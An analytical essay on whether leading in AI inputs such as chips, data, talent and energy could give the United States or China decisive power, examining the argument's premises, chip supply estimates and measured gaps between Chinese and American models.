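# Does Leading in AI Inputs Give a Country Decisive Power? The Argument and the US-China Case

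## The claim and the steps it depends on

Governments and technology companies now treat artificial intelligence (AI) as a source of national power, and many of them describe the United States and China as rivals in an AI race. The usual argument is that the country with the most computing power, data, talent and energy will build the best AI. That AI would make the country richer and its armed forces stronger, and the gap may grow until no other great power can resist. People often go on to argue that China could gain a major military advantage this way, so the United States and its allies should keep it from getting the most advanced chips.

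People have been defending and attacking this reasoning since at least 2017, often with different versions of it in mind.

### What AI is made from

Ben Buchanan, writing in 2020 for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, summarised modern AI in one sentence: "Machine learning systems use computing power to execute algorithms that learn from data." He called these three components the AI triad. Data are the examples a system learns from, and algorithms are the procedures it uses to learn. Computing power, or compute, comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres. Developers need it both to train a model (the finished system that people use) and to run it.

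Buchanan's worked example was GPT-3, OpenAI's text generator. The engineers gathered almost a trillion words and filtered them. They devised an algorithm with around 175 billion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts as it learns, and trained it for days on high-performance computers to predict the next word. Some of its text convinced 88 percent of readers that a human had written it. Older AI, such as IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, drew heavily on knowledge that grandmasters had supplied in advance. That kind of expertise is hard to count, but a government can count chip shipments or stop them at a border. This is one reason people now discuss national strength in AI in terms of inputs.

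AI inputs are compute, data, algorithms, talent, energy and capital. The first three made up the list in 2020, and talent joined them almost at once. Energy followed as companies planned data centres that needed as much electricity as whole power stations produce. In January 2025 OpenAI told American policymakers that "chips, data, energy and talent are the keys to winning on AI". Capital is the latest addition, because training the largest models now costs more than most companies or countries can raise.

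Some AI inputs are far easier for one state to deny to another than others. Know-how spreads through published papers, job changes and conversation. *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan, 2025) points out that compute is physical and comes from a narrow, specialised supply chain, so governments can use policy to control it. That is why arguments about AI and world power so often focus on chips. Buchanan, who considered compute important early on and later worked on AI policy in the Biden administration, said in late 2025 that events had borne out his view (*Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, ChinaTalk podcast).

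### Great powers and the balance between them

A great power is a state strong enough to defend itself against any other state and to shape events far outside its own region. Scholars have never agreed on a threshold, but every current list includes the United States and China, and most include Russia, largely because of its nuclear weapons. The balance of power is the relative strength of these states. If AI doubled the output of every great power at once, all of them would be richer, but the balance would stay roughly the same.

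Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, argues that new technology can shift the balance of power by changing who would win a war or by changing the size of the economy that pays for the armed forces. Horowitz compares AI to electricity or the combustion engine, general-purpose technologies that improve over time and are used in most of the economy. Analysts can estimate what a hundred more missiles would add, because a missile does one thing, but nobody can make that estimate for electricity.

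Many military applications of AI change how soldiers fight, for instance by sorting drone footage faster than human analysts can. *Artificial Intelligence on the Battlefield* (Davis, 2019) reserves the word "strategic" for actions "capable of causing a shift in the balance of power", such as finding and targeting an enemy's mobile nuclear missiles. Davis allows that enough small battlefield gains might add up to a strategic one, but a successful battlefield application does not by itself show that this has happened.

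### From a school lesson to official policy

The best-known version of the claim comes from Vladimir Putin. On 1 September 2017, in a "science lesson" for the start of the Russian school year, he told students that whoever leads in AI "will become the ruler of the world". Meyer (2017) reported the remark to Western readers in *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World*. AP's *Putin* (2017) reports a less famous part of the lesson, in which he warned against letting anyone gain a monopoly in AI and offered to share Russia's knowledge with other countries.

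Six weeks earlier China's State Council, the country's cabinet, had issued its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) reads, "AI has become a new focus of international competition," and the plan's stated aims include building a "first-mover advantage" for China. The plan calls for China to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, reach a world-leading level in some technologies by 2025, and become the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. It also lists weaknesses, including high-end chips and a supply of top talent "far from meeting demand". Much of the text concerns industry, an ageing population, public services and social control. National defence appears throughout, but the plan contains nothing like Putin's prediction that the leader in AI will rule the world.

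The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress created and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt chaired, gave the claim its official form in Washington. In its *Interim Report and Third Quarter Recommendations* (2020), NSCAI told Congress that countries that win in "computing, data, and talent" will be "positioned to win a much larger game". Schmidt and Work were blunter about the opponent in their *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, the covering letter to the 2021 final report: "we must win the AI competition that is intensifying strategic competition with China".

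The second Trump administration made the same claim more forcefully. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) says that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and "reap broad economic and military benefits". Crowdfund Insider's *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025) quotes David Sacks, then the president's adviser on AI, as saying that the country "must win the AI race" to remain the leading economic and military power.

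By then, AI companies were making the case themselves. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, warned in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that parity in AI could help China take a "commanding lead on the global stage", in AI and every other field. In its policy paper *2028* (2026), Anthropic says it expects AI will soon be powerful enough "to alter the balance of power among nations".

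### Three claims that sound alike

These statements differ a good deal in strength. The weakest, the relevance claim, is that AI matters to national power, as steel and electricity did. Hardly anyone disputes it. The edge claim is stronger. It says that a country whose AI is ahead of its rivals' gains some advantage over them, perhaps faster growth or better intelligence gathering. Putin's remark is an example of the dominance claim, which is that a lead in AI lets a country prevail over every other great power.

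Official language makes it easy to confuse the three claims. The Action Plan refers to a "race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence", but dominance in AI is a market position, and a country could hold it without dominating anybody. GovCIO's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance* quotes President Trump as writing in the same document that breakthroughs in AI and similar fields "have the potential to reshape the global balance of power", which is compatible with all three claims.

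The slide matters most when it affects evidence, as it clearly does in the NSCAI letter of 2020. The letter cited a few recent feats to support its "much larger game". An AI-powered command system had shot down a cruise missile in a test, an AI pilot had beaten an experienced human in a simulated dogfight, and modelling with AI had cut the cost of designing aircraft. Each is good evidence for the relevance claim, that AI can do military work. None of them shows how two countries compare, how far ahead one would have to be, or how an advantage would affect the outcome of a war.

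A more recent example is *America Needs a Comprehensive National Security Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (Mahmood, 2026), published by the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration. The essay opens with the fact that AI systems have uncovered thousands of software flaws in supposedly secure infrastructure, and within a few paragraphs it claims that "AI will determine the geopolitical future". It also says that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, take an average of three months to match the frontier. An ability that spreads that fast could be very dangerous and still give its first owner only a brief advantage.

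The dominance claim needs evidence more like the economic history that Paul Scharre, of the Washington think tank CNAS, cites in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021). In 1790 Europe and India each had about a quarter of the world's manufacturing output and China had roughly a third. By 1900, after the industrial revolution, Europe had 62 percent, China six and India less than two, and by 1914 Europeans occupied or controlled over 80 percent of the world's land. In this case a technological gap between societies did end in domination, but that took more than a century, and the gap was between industrial states and states with hardly any modern industry. Scharre counts both Britain and Germany as early industrialisers, and neither could dominate the other.

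### The five premises

Amodei's essay sets out nearly the whole argument in a few paragraphs. He writes that more computing power yields better models, and that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things will take millions of chips. If China cannot get them, only the United States and its allies will have such systems, at least for a time. Because AI can help to build better AI, a process known as recursive self-improvement, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". If China does get the chips, the two countries may be level in AI, but China could put more talent, money and attention into military uses and draw on its large industrial base. Amodei sees export controls, the laws that require a licence to sell listed goods abroad, as the only thing that can keep the chips from China. He hedges most of these steps with "could" or "might", but people who repeat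 the argument tend to drop those words.

Laid out in order, the premises are:

1. More AI inputs produce a lasting lead in models.
2. Better models produce more economic and military power.
3. That gain can become decisive.
4. China could turn access to AI inputs into a military edge.
5. Controls can prevent this at an acceptable cost.

The general claim about world power needs only the first three premises and would apply to any country. The case for controls relies on the last two. Someone could therefore doubt that AI will ever let one great power dominate the rest and still favour controls, because they think even an ordinary Chinese military edge is worth some effort to prevent. Someone else could believe in decisive advantage but oppose controls because they expect them to fail. Premise 4 is also partly independent of the first three. Amodei says China could pull ahead with AI no better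 than America's, through its factories and its military focus.

The premises are less likely to all be true than any one of them is alone. If each had an 80 percent chance of being true and they were independent, the chance that the first three were all true would be about 51 percent, and the chance for all five would be about 33 percent. But the premises are not independent. If AI soon begins to improve itself quickly, a lead is more likely both to last and to become decisive, so the chance that all the premises are true is higher than multiplication suggests.

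The first premise can be tested by tracking the model lead, the number of months by which one country's best models are ahead of another's. A lead that held or widened as the gap in compute widened would support the premise, while one that stayed short despite a large gap would count against it. Egan reports that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given level of ability about every eight months, which gives a rough yardstick. Suppose a follower has a tenth of the leader's training compute but learns all of the leader's methods. It would need a little over three halvings, or about 27 months, to reach the leader's present level. If the real lag is much shorter, the follower must be closing the gap in some other way. It may have more chips than outsiders think, or it may be using distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

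Both rivals have AI, so tests of the second premise have to compare the best models with slightly older ones. Faster growth or better military performance in the country with the newer models would support the premise, provided nothing else explained the difference. Cases where using a technology well mattered more than having the best version first would count against it. In Horowitz's example, the Royal Navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918 but saw its planes as spotters for battleships, while the American and Japanese navies turned the ship into a mobile airfield and transformed naval war. Even the 2025 AI Action Plan describes the present bottleneck as "limited and slow adoption", particularly in large organisations, and not necessarily the models.

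In the third premise, "decisive" refers to a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder can impose its will on all rivals and they cannot stop it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, popularized the idea in a 2024 essay. Nuclear weapons are the obvious obstacle, because a state with a second-strike capability can retaliate after absorbing an attack. Evidence for the premise would include signs that AI could help an attacker find and destroy most of an enemy's nuclear forces and shoot down what remained, which Davis thinks could upset deterrence. Signs that AI can improve itself faster than rivals can respond would also support the premise. Evidence that submarines and mobile launchers will stay hidden, or that rivals have time to copy or sabotage a leader's systems, would weaken it.

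The fourth premise depends on fielding time, the interval between a model's existence and its routine use by military units, and on whether that interval is shorter for China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) than for the American armed forces. Demonstrations by the PLA prove little about this. In its paper, Anthropic expects new abilities to reach the field "in weeks, not years". Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, answers in ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* that armed forces took decades to absorb electricity, whose main effects came in communications, transport and logistics. He grants that AI could be different, especially if it speeds up its own development. Records of what Chinese units buy, train with and use could settle much of this.

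The fifth premise involves two questions that people often treat as one: whether controls work and what their downsides are. Washington has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Judging whether the controls work means comparing what China has built with what it would have built had it been free to buy the chips. Good Chinese models are therefore not enough to show that the controls failed, nor is a chip shortage in China enough to show that they succeeded. The downsides include lost sales, friction with allies and any boost the controls give to China's own industry. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) raises the possibility that the controls are speeding up the progress they were meant to slow. Ding adds that whether the controls are worthwhile depends on how soon AI transforms national power. If that happens within two or three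 years, delaying China now could be very valuable. If the effects take ten years or more, China has time to build its own chip supply, which later controls could not restrict.

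## AI inputs and who holds them

The United States has several times as much AI computing power as China, and its companies spend far more on it. China uses about twice as much electricity and trains more scientists and engineers. Neither country has a clear overall lead in data. Most of these comparisons are less precise than they sound in speeches, and ranking the two countries overall requires deciding how the inputs combine.

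### Compute

Analysts count compute in H100-equivalents. The H100 is an AI chip that Nvidia, the leading American designer, began shipping in 2022. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses the usual conversion, which divides a chip's peak operations per second by the H100's, so a chip half as fast counts as half an H100.

The research group Epoch AI has made most of the public estimates. In October 2026 it used customs and production records to trace where AI chips had gone since 2022. According to its *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 percent of the computing power ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself.

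Other counts differ, mostly because they measure different things. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* gives Chinese companies just over 5 percent of the world total at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. Epoch AI separately estimated that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by then. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total, and including it would raise the 5 percent share to 7 or 8 percent. A chart in the bank MUFG's newsletter, *The AI Weekly* (2026), gives the United States 75 percent of "frontier AI compute" and China 15 percent. The chart credits Epoch AI and the Federal Reserve, but the Federal Reserve (2026) describes its Chinese figures as lower bounds because they cover only verified systems.

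Chinese companies also rent American compute through the cloud. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimated that China would own less than 5 percent as much compute as America in 2026. King added that renting even a modest share of American cloud capacity, which Chinese firms could then do freely, might raise China's total by more than 60 percent. Nobody outside the cloud companies knows how much Chinese firms rent. Leaving rentals aside, these sources put China's stock at between a twentieth and a fifth of America's. America clearly has more, but the exact percentage depends on the definition used.

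The unit also ignores memory, even though many AI tasks, especially running a finished model, are limited by how quickly a chip receives data. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, found that the computing speed of Nvidia's chips doubled every 1.4 to 1.7 years, while the speed of their memory took more than three years to double. Counting operations therefore overstates the newest Nvidia chips' performance on these tasks. China's official statistics are also hard to use. Hanso (2025), in *More Than Meets the AI*, cites a government target of 300 exaflops (billions of billions of operations per second) for 2025, but that target covers all national computing capacity, measured at a different numerical precision, and does not convert neatly into AI chips.

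### Where China's chip industry is stuck

Chipmaking begins with lithography machines, which use light to print circuits onto silicon wafers. The finest circuits need machines that use extreme ultraviolet light, and export controls keep those machines out of China. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, uses older machines and prints a single layer in several passes, which is slower and more expensive. Epoch AI reports that SMIC's best mass-production process fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre. The process that Taiwan's TSMC will use for Nvidia's Rubin chips fits 224 million. Epoch AI does not expect China to have its own extreme ultraviolet machines until after 2030.

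A logic die is the printed silicon that does the calculating. The manufacturer places high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside it, in stacks of memory chips, so that data can reach the die quickly. A package joins these parts into a finished chip, and tens of thousands of these chips go into a data centre with its own power, cooling and network.

For now, China's tightest bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory (HBM). SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* calculates that SMIC could make tens of millions of dies a year for Ascend, Huawei's line of AI chips, if it devoted all its advanced capacity to them. But those dies are useless without memory, and CXMT, China's largest memory maker, is only beginning to produce HBM in quantity. Huawei has relied on foreign supplies. Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million foreign HBM stacks before American controls on them took effect in December 2024,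 and Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out during 2026.

Analysts disagree about how quickly China can close its gap in high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Epoch AI places Chinese HBM two generations behind the best, while Futurum's *Escape Velocity* places it one generation behind. Even on Epoch AI's figures, the gap shrinks fast. Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 as Chinese factories can supply to Huawei, and 11 times as much in 2028. But by then the weakness of Huawei's logic dies matters more, because Nvidia will pair each gigabyte of memory with nine times as much computing power.

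Software also slows China down. The Chinese company DeepSeek could not complete a training run for its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, even with help from Huawei engineers, so it went back to Nvidia. Huawei can still build large data centres. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes one operating in Inner Mongolia with the computing power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, at a cost of about $6.4 billion. It has 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

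### Huawei against Nvidia

People who defend chip controls often say that Huawei will produce 4 percent as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent as much in 2027. Anthropic's *2028* paper repeats both numbers. They come from McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which the Council on Foreign Relations published in December 2025. McGuire took the performance of each chip from the two companies' published roadmaps and multiplied it by the number of chips each company would make. For Nvidia, he started from 4.5 million chips in 2025 and assumed growth of 50 percent a year. For Huawei, he ran two cases because public estimates of its output varied widely.

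The 4 and 2 percent figures come from the case that favours Huawei, in which it makes two million chips in 2026 and four million in 2027. McGuire's median case halves those chip counts, which gives Huawei under 3 percent in 2026 and 1 percent in 2027.

Epoch AI published a rival estimate in September 2026, based on memory supply, that Huawei would make 1.5 million chips that year. About 750,000 of them use a slower kind of memory instead of HBM, 430,000 use stockpiled foreign HBM or HBM smuggled in 2025, 240,000 use Chinese HBM, and 80,000 use newly smuggled HBM. Together they equal 880,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 23 million for Nvidia.

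| Estimate | Huawei chips in 2026 | Share of Nvidia's computing power in 2026 | Later share |
|---|---|---|---|
| McGuire, median case | 1 million | under 3% | 1% in 2027 |
| McGuire, high case | 2 million | 4% | 2% in 2027 |
| Epoch AI, all memory sources | 1.5 million | under 4% | no figure |
| Epoch AI, Chinese HBM only | 240,000 | about 0.5% | about 1% in 2028 |

The two studies agree on the share but not on volume. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 chips in 2025, the figure McGuire assumed in his high case and called "very aggressive". So Huawei did better than most analysts expected, but this barely changed the comparison. Epoch AI also tested an extreme case in which Huawei smuggles ten times as much HBM in 2028 as Chinese factories supply to it. Huawei would still reach only 11 percent of Nvidia's output.

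Nvidia disputes that China is a weak rival. Its spokesperson told The Wire China that China's ability to produce competitive AI systems at scale "is a fact". Bernstein Research forecasts, according to the news site Forkast, that Chinese suppliers will meet 55 percent of China's demand for AI chips by 2027, up from 17 percent in 2023, and that capacity will exceed demand by 2028. Much of this is compatible with the 4 percent figure. Nvidia now sells almost nothing in China, so Huawei can take half of the Chinese market with a small fraction of Nvidia's output. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* reports growth from $7.5 billion in 2025. Bernstein and McGuire do disagree about 2028, when Bernstein expects a surplus of Chinese chips and McGuire expects a worsening shortage. If Chinese memory makers beat their targets, Bernstein could be right about the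 domestic market and Huawei could still trail Nvidia badly.

None of these figures compares the two countries. They leave out other Chinese designers, such as Cambricon, and they leave out Google, which designs its own chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Google's supplier Broadcom shipped two million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026 alone, more than twice what Huawei will make all year. The figures also measure a year's production, while a country's stock includes chips it has bought or smuggled.

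### Capital and energy

Spending on data centres is the usual measure of capital. McGuire found in late 2025 that American cloud companies were investing seven times as much in AI data centres as their Chinese competitors, and he cites a Goldman Sachs projection that the gap will reach nine times by 2027. The gap in AI revenue is similar. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10 percent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

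These figures come from company accounts, so they are more reliable than most, but they understate China's resources. Beijing has put tens of billions of dollars of state money into AI and chips. McGuire also thinks Chinese cloud companies spend little mainly because they cannot get the chips. If so, the capital gap partly double-counts the compute gap. Prices also affect what the spending buys. By Epoch AI's rough price estimates, a dollar spent on a current Nvidia chip buys 3.4 times as many operations as a dollar spent on Huawei's best chip, but about the same memory speed.

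For energy, analysts look at how much electricity data centres use and how much the whole country could supply. *The Weakest Link*, a 2025 paper by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, estimates that American data centres used 184 to 231 terawatt-hours in 2024 and Chinese ones used 140. China's total electricity consumption was about double America's. The data-centre figures include a lot of computing unrelated to AI, and they predate a year in which the world's stock of AI compute tripled, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. National consumption is a firmer number, but it covers all uses of electricity, including industry and homes. It indicates how much power a government might redirect, but is little help in estimating how soon a particular data centre can get a connection.

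Better chips also do more computation with the same amount of electricity. Nvidia says its Rubin chips deliver 5.4 times as much performance per megawatt as the previous generation. China therefore uses part of its larger electricity supply to make up for less efficient chips.

### Data

The claim that China leads in data usually rests on its population. ARI counts more than a billion internet users in China, against 316 million in the United States, and over 700 million surveillance cameras in China. It also counts at least 47 American copyright lawsuits over AI training, against about five in China. American platforms, however, collect data from users in nearly every country. There is no sensible unit for adding all this up, because the value of data depends on its use. For training a model that writes software, a terabyte of street video is little use compared with a terabyte of working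 code.

*Messier than Oil*, a CSET brief on data and military AI, argues that data are not interchangeable the way oil is. It therefore disputes the investor Kai-Fu Lee's remark that if data is the new oil, "China is the new Saudi Arabia". Military AI needs data from the setting where it will operate. *The Geopolitics of Data*, a summary of the brief, gives the example of a self-driving tank on ground full of shell craters, which would learn nothing useful from the traffic data of civilian self-driving cars. Beijing's power to order its companies to hand over such data would therefore not help it train the tank.

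CSET proposes a better test: for each application, which country first has data that is stored, cleaned, labelled and prepared for training? That country can start experimenting while the other is still preparing its data. By this test, a small army with well-kept records could be ahead of a huge one. CSET adds that newer methods may reduce the need for large real-world datasets, though it is unsure how well they suit military work.

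Later events fit this account. DefenseScoop's *Data from half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage* (2026) reports on a company that offers AI developers labelled footage from the war, which its chief executive promotes as real rather than simulated. American officers have trouble using even the data they already own. In GovCIO's *Military Leaders Say AI Needs Better Data to Reach the Battlefield*, they say the biggest obstacle to using AI in combat is giving it access to the right data inside the right security systems. China's large population does not help the PLA with this problem.

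### Talent

Counts of AI talent can classify researchers by where they were born, where they trained or where they work. Someone who was born in Wuhan, earned a doctorate in California and joined a company there counts as Chinese by birth and American by training and employment. Counts of the same researchers can therefore support opposite claims about which country leads.

Most of China's large talent figures measure how many people it trains. ARI cites a projection that China would produce 77,000 STEM doctorates in 2025, against roughly 40,000 in the United States. The American figure includes foreign students, some of whom go home, and both figures include fields outside AI, such as botany and civil engineering. China had about seven million software engineers in 2023 and the United States four million, but few in either country could design a frontier model. For elite AI researchers,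 ARI relies on data from the think tank MacroPolo, which show that the United States still led in attracting them as of 2022.

That last measure matters most for frontier models, but it is also the oldest. It is four years old, and people in this field change employers every year or two. Anthropic describes the talent in Chinese labs as "world-class", even though it has every reason to play up China's weaknesses. It seems safest to say that China trains more people, that America had the edge in elite researchers in 2022, and that the gap today is uncertain.

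### Two ways of adding them up

ARI argues that "AI systems are ultimately only as strong as their weakest input." A data centre without electricity is useless, however many chips it holds. ARI uses this reasoning to warn that America could run short of power or people. Anthropic uses it to argue that China's strengths in talent, energy and data are irrelevant while it lacks compute.

The other view is that plenty of one input can make up for a shortage of another. Good researchers can plan experiments more carefully and so need fewer of them, and cheap electricity makes it affordable to run inefficient chips.

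Economists write both views as cases of one formula. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, apply it to AI research, where K is the compute a company uses for research, L is the labour of its researchers and γ is the weight on compute:

F = [γK^r + (1 − γ)L^r]^(1/r), with r = (σ − 1)/σ

The important term is σ, the elasticity of substitution. When σ is close to zero, only the scarcer input affects output. When σ is above one, more of either input can make up for less of the other, and this becomes easier as σ rises.

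This example compares China with the United States on three equally weighted inputs, with the American level of each set at 100. Chinese compute is about 14, based on Epoch AI's shares. Based on ARI's figures, Chinese electricity is 200 and Chinese talent is about 190, with new doctorates as a crude measure of talent.

| How the inputs combine | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Scarcest input sets the limit (σ near 0) | 100 | 14 |
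| Limited substitution (σ = 1) | 100 | 81 |
| Easy substitution (σ = 2.58) | 100 | 117 |
| Perfect substitution (a simple average) | 100 | 135 |

With the same stocks, China is far behind the United States if the scarcest input sets the score, but well ahead if inputs are perfect substitutes. Under perfect substitution, the United States would regain first place if compute carried a little more than half of the total weight. The scarcest-input result is more robust. If the United States could power only half of its chips, its score would fall to 50, still well above China's 14.

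Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to salaries in those years, and the companies shifted heavily from staff towards chips, which gives the σ of 2.58 in the table. The researchers then measured compute as the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. Those models kept growing, so each such experiment became more expensive, and on this measure σ was about zero. The data are not enough to settle which estimate is right. There are only 27 observations, and the researchers had to assume that every company spent a third as much compute on research as on training. The study also covers only research inside companies, so applying its σ to whole countries is only illustrative.

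The scarcest-input rule looks closer to the truth for China's present position. Huawei provides the best real example of substitution. It links 384 weak chips into one system where Nvidia links 72 strong ones, which takes more power and engineering. But this method also uses more chips, which China is short of. McGuire notes that DeepSeek has repeatedly named access to compute as its biggest constraint. Talent may become easier to replace. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models AI research as a set of tasks that all have to be done, and assumes that better AI steadily shrinks the share only humans can do. If that is right, a country with spare compute could use it in place of some of the researchers it lacks.

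### What a government can withhold

China generates its own electricity, educates its own engineers and has its own savings to invest, so other governments can do little to cut off these inputs. The US government can refuse visas, but that may send good researchers back to Chinese labs. Much of the data used to train general models is on the open internet. Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, point out that a state could also attack a rival's data centres, power or water supply, citing Iran's drone attacks on data centres.

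Chips are the exception because of the narrow supply chain that Egan described. According to *The Great AI Game* (Späth, 2026), a country can buy oil from many sellers, but monopolies or near-monopolies control several layers of AI's supply chain. *The U.S. Has AI Competition All Wrong*, a 2020 *Foreign Affairs* essay reprinted by Al Majalla, states that Japan, the Netherlands and the United States hold more than 90 percent of the market for chipmaking equipment. If their governments agree, they can therefore cut off almost the whole supply. The essay considers equipment a better target than chips because a chip ban gives Chinese manufacturers a protected market in which to improve, while China is less likely to be able to build the equipment itself.

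China has similar leverage. In 2023 it processed 99 percent of the world's heavy rare earths, which are used in the magnets in data-centre cooling systems and in parts of the computing hardware. China and the United States can therefore each withhold something that the other would need years to replace.

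## Whether more inputs produce a lasting lead in models

The United States leads China in AI models, but by less than its lead in chips would suggest. A simple calculation from the compute gap puts Chinese models roughly 8 to 27 months behind, depending on how fast compute and algorithms improve, but most measurements in 2026 put them three to eight months behind. The reasons the measured gap is smaller than the calculated one matter to the first premise because they also affect whether the lead will last.

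### Scaling laws and better algorithms

A scaling law is a regularity that researchers found by experiment. As developers make a model larger and train it on more data, which takes more compute, its errors fall along a smooth curve. Gupta and Reddie (2026), in *The LLM Mirage*, trace the idea from the Chinese company Baidu, whose researchers described the pattern for model size and data, to OpenAI, which extended it to the kind of model behind today's chatbots. In 2022 Google's DeepMind studied how best to divide a fixed compute budget between a larger model and more data. Its researchers fitted this formula to their Chinchilla family of models:

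L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the model's average error when it predicts the next piece of text, N is its number of parameters and D is the amount of training text. E is the error that remains however large the model gets, and the other letters are constants. The exponents α and β both came out near 0.3. Increasing both parameters and data tenfold therefore roughly halves the removable part of the error, but takes about a hundred times the compute.

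More compute keeps improving models, but each further improvement takes several times as much compute as the last. A country with ten times the compute reaches each level of ability sooner, rather than getting models that are ten times as good, so analysts usually express a lead in months.

The formula predicts a model's errors on text, not how useful or dangerous the model is. Gupta and Reddie cite critics who consider it a category error to equate training compute with reasoning ability. They add that specialised military systems need little compute. Ukraine's forces use models with only millions of parameters, on hardware about a fourteenth as powerful as an Nvidia H200 chip. This is a good objection to using compute to measure every military use of AI, but a weaker objection to the first premise, which is about the best general models. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) concludes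 that compute is the biggest factor in which companies can compete at the frontier of general models.

Algorithms improve at the same time. By Egan's figure, better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given result about every eight months. At that rate, a developer can repeat last year's result with about a third of the compute.

### From compute to months

Suppose the leader has R times as much compute as the follower, and the compute behind frontier models grows by a factor of g each year. The follower's lag is then:

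lag in months = 12 × ln(R) / ln(g)

If R is 9 and g is 3, for example, the formula gives 24 months. The leader had the follower's present compute two years ago, because compute that triples every year grows ninefold in two years.

Published estimates of the two countries' chip stocks imply that R is between 5 and 20, so 6 and 12 are reasonable values to try. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute used to train frontier models was growing by a factor of four to five each year, so g could be 4.5. Better algorithms multiply the effect of that compute by another 2.8 each year, which raises g to about 13. Growth may have slowed since. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in a recent year. If training compute grew only that fast, g would be 3, or 8.5 with better algorithms.

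| Yearly growth (g) | Lag if R is 6 | Lag if R is 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (compute only, slower growth) | 20 months | 27 months |
| 4.5 (compute only) | 14 months | 20 months |
| 8.5 (slower growth plus better algorithms) | 10 months | 14 months |
| 13 (compute plus better algorithms) | 8 months | 12 months |

The compute-only rows apply if the follower's methods are as outdated as its hardware, and the other rows apply if it knows everything the leader knows and lacks only the chips. China is probably closer to the second case because so much of the field's knowledge is public.

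In both cases the follower's compute is growing too. At Egan's halving rate, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute lags by about 27 months if its own compute stays constant. If its compute grows as fast as the leader's, the lag is about 11 months when g is 13.

Anthropic hopes that tighter controls could secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months, and cites a study's forecast that the controls would leave America with about 11 times China's compute. For that ratio, the formula gives a lead of 11 months if g is 13 and 19 months if g is 4.5, so Anthropic's range is close to the lead predicted from compute alone. That range assumes that Chinese companies lose nearly every other way to catch up.

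### What the measurements show

Most measurements of the lead use benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. The analyst scores a Chinese model, finds the earliest American model that did as well, and counts the time between their release dates. Raschka (2026) did this in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, using an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The best open-weight model on 3 December 2026 was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and the leading public model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

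In April, the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro using a method from school examinations. The method estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty, and assumes that the chance of success depends only on the difference between the two. Based on results from 16 benchmarks and 35 models, DeepSeek V4 Pro matched OpenAI's GPT-5, which was then about eight months old. In July, CAISI (2026) reported a smaller gap for GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai had released in June. GLM-5.2 matched an American model from December in overall ability and one from February in cybersecurity.

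The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measures open models' lag in cyber skills by comparing GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro with older closed models, whose developers keep the parameters private. Epoch AI publishes a general index and a separate one for cybersecurity. According to its *Open-weight models*, the best open model on the cybersecurity index in October was GLM-5.3, Z.ai's successor to GLM-5.2.

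| Source | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Best open-weight model against best public closed model | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open against closed models since January 2026, general ability | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Open against closed models, cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | Chinese against American models, general ability | 7 months on average, range 4–14 |
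| UK AISI, mid-2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, cybersecurity | 4–7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 6 months overall, 4 in cybersecurity |
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, general ability | 8 months |

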